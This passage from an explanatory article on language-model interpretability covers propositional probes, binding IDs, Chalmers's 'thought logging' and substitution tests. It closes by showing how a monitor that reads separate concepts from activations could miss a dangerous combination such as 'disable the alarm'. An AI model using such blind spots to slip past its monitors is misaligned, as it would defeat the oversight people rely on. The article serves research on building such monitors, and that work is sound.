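| Story, "opposite" | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, "opposite" | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish story, fine-tuned | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

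The instruction to answer the opposite had almost no effect on the probes, so the model must still have recorded the facts correctly. The probes' mistakes often came from the separate items. In Spanish stories, for example, the food probe identified the right foods only 58% of the time.

In a third test, the researchers gave the model texts that stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers tended to follow the stereotype even when the text contradicted it. The tags were less biased than the answers, but still biased. Sometimes the model itself seems to have linked the wrong items, and reading its activations can't correct that error.

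The method also represents less of each statement than it seems to. These texts mention countries only as places where someone lives, so the probes can output "lives in" whenever they detect a country. They would not distinguish living in Italy from being born there. A statement such as "Greg admires Laura" would be harder still, because both items are names and the method has no way to mark who admires whom. Feng and colleagues suggest role-filler binding as a possible extension.

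It is also unclear how far the method extends to longer texts. With three people, the tags of the second and third were too similar to tell apart reliably, even though swapping them worked. A model may also never represent a whole situation at a single token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes trained on Llama-3.1-70B as it processed texts about the changing contents of seven boxes. The probes did not recover the state of all the boxes from the activation at the final token. An interpretability method might therefore have to assemble the situation from many tokens, as Feng and colleagues' method does.

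### Statements and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers need to recover statements, which he calls propositions, and not just concepts. For example, researchers who detect only the concepts "kill" and "humans" can't tell whether the system represents "Kill humans" or its opposite. They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

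Chalmers calls this program propositional interpretability. Its central challenge is what he calls "thought logging", recording a system's most relevant attitudes over time. A log might include the belief that Greg is a nurse, or the desire for a door to be open. He allows for "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, such as a thermostat's, which can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. The contents of attitudes also don't have to be structured like sentences. A mouse's representation of places, for example, can be map-like.

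Feng and colleagues describe the statements they recover as the model's beliefs about the text. That label is reasonable for their experiments, but the probes don't identify the model's attitude toward those statements. A model might link "Greg" to "nurse" in the same way whether it treats the text as true, as fiction or as a supposition.

A substitution test could help here if a model represents attitude and content separately. Suppose a model controls a robot, and part of an activation supposedly marks "the door is open" as a goal. Replacing that part with one that marks a belief should make the robot stop trying to open the door and instead walk toward the doorway. The reverse swap should make it try to open a door that it had treated as open. If the model started to act on a different proposition after a swap, the replaced part would not represent attitude separately from content.

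Even a perfect interpretation of a network's activations would give an incomplete log of its attitudes. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those a system has without currently using them, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He places the first kind in a network's activations and the second in its weights, which these tests don't examine.

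### Arrangement, computation and the choice of roles

Knowing how a network arranges its content doesn't explain how it computes an answer. In Zhang and McCoy's experiment, patching worked at the subject's token in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Their formulas reproduced this shift, but only because they had fitted a separate formula to each layer. The formulas describe where the subject is represented in each layer, but not what moves that information between tokens. To find out, researchers would have to study the attention heads and weights, as Prakash and colleagues did when they traced how a model looks up a drink.

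The tests also need a hypothesis about the roles. Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand and gave every sentence the same structure, so they could be fairly sure what the models had to represent. This makes sense for testing a formula, but reading an ordinary conversation would also require finding the roles, which is the hardest part. Soulos and colleagues showed that a second network can learn the roles, and worked out afterward what most of them meant. For a large model's unrestricted text, some of the learned roles might have no obvious meaning.

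A part with no obvious meaning can still pass a substitution test, because the test requires only a prediction about what will change. For example, researchers could exchange binding IDs before anyone knew that they mainly represent order. Chalmers similarly expects that words such as "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems, and that researchers will have to develop more precise categories. But a log written in unfamiliar categories would be less useful for quickly telling whether a system was planning something dangerous.

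Nearly all the published tests use open-weight models and sentences from a few templates. The propositional probes read a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, which was released in 2023.

### What a negative result would mean

A failed substitution has different consequences for a reader of activations depending on what else works:

| Finding | What a reader can still do |
|---|---|
| Hand-written roles fail, but learned roles work | Read statements, after working out what the roles mean |
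| Edits work for known pairs, but nobody can calculate new ones | Recognize combinations already on a list |
| A probe finds a statement, but swapping it changes nothing | Learn what information is available, but not what the model used |
| Swaps fail with every scheme and at every layer tested | Predict some behavior from whole activations, without dividing them into statements |

The second row matters most for monitoring. In Feng and colleagues' small world, a reader who can combine separate items needs to recognize only 131 items. If the model stored each combination as a single unit, the reader would need 4,260 detectors and examples of every combination to train them. Ordinary language has far more combinations, and the dangerous ones may be missing from the examples. A monitor that recognized "disable" and "alarm" in other contexts might then miss "disable the alarm". A lack of alerts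 would mean only that no combination on the monitor's list had occurred.
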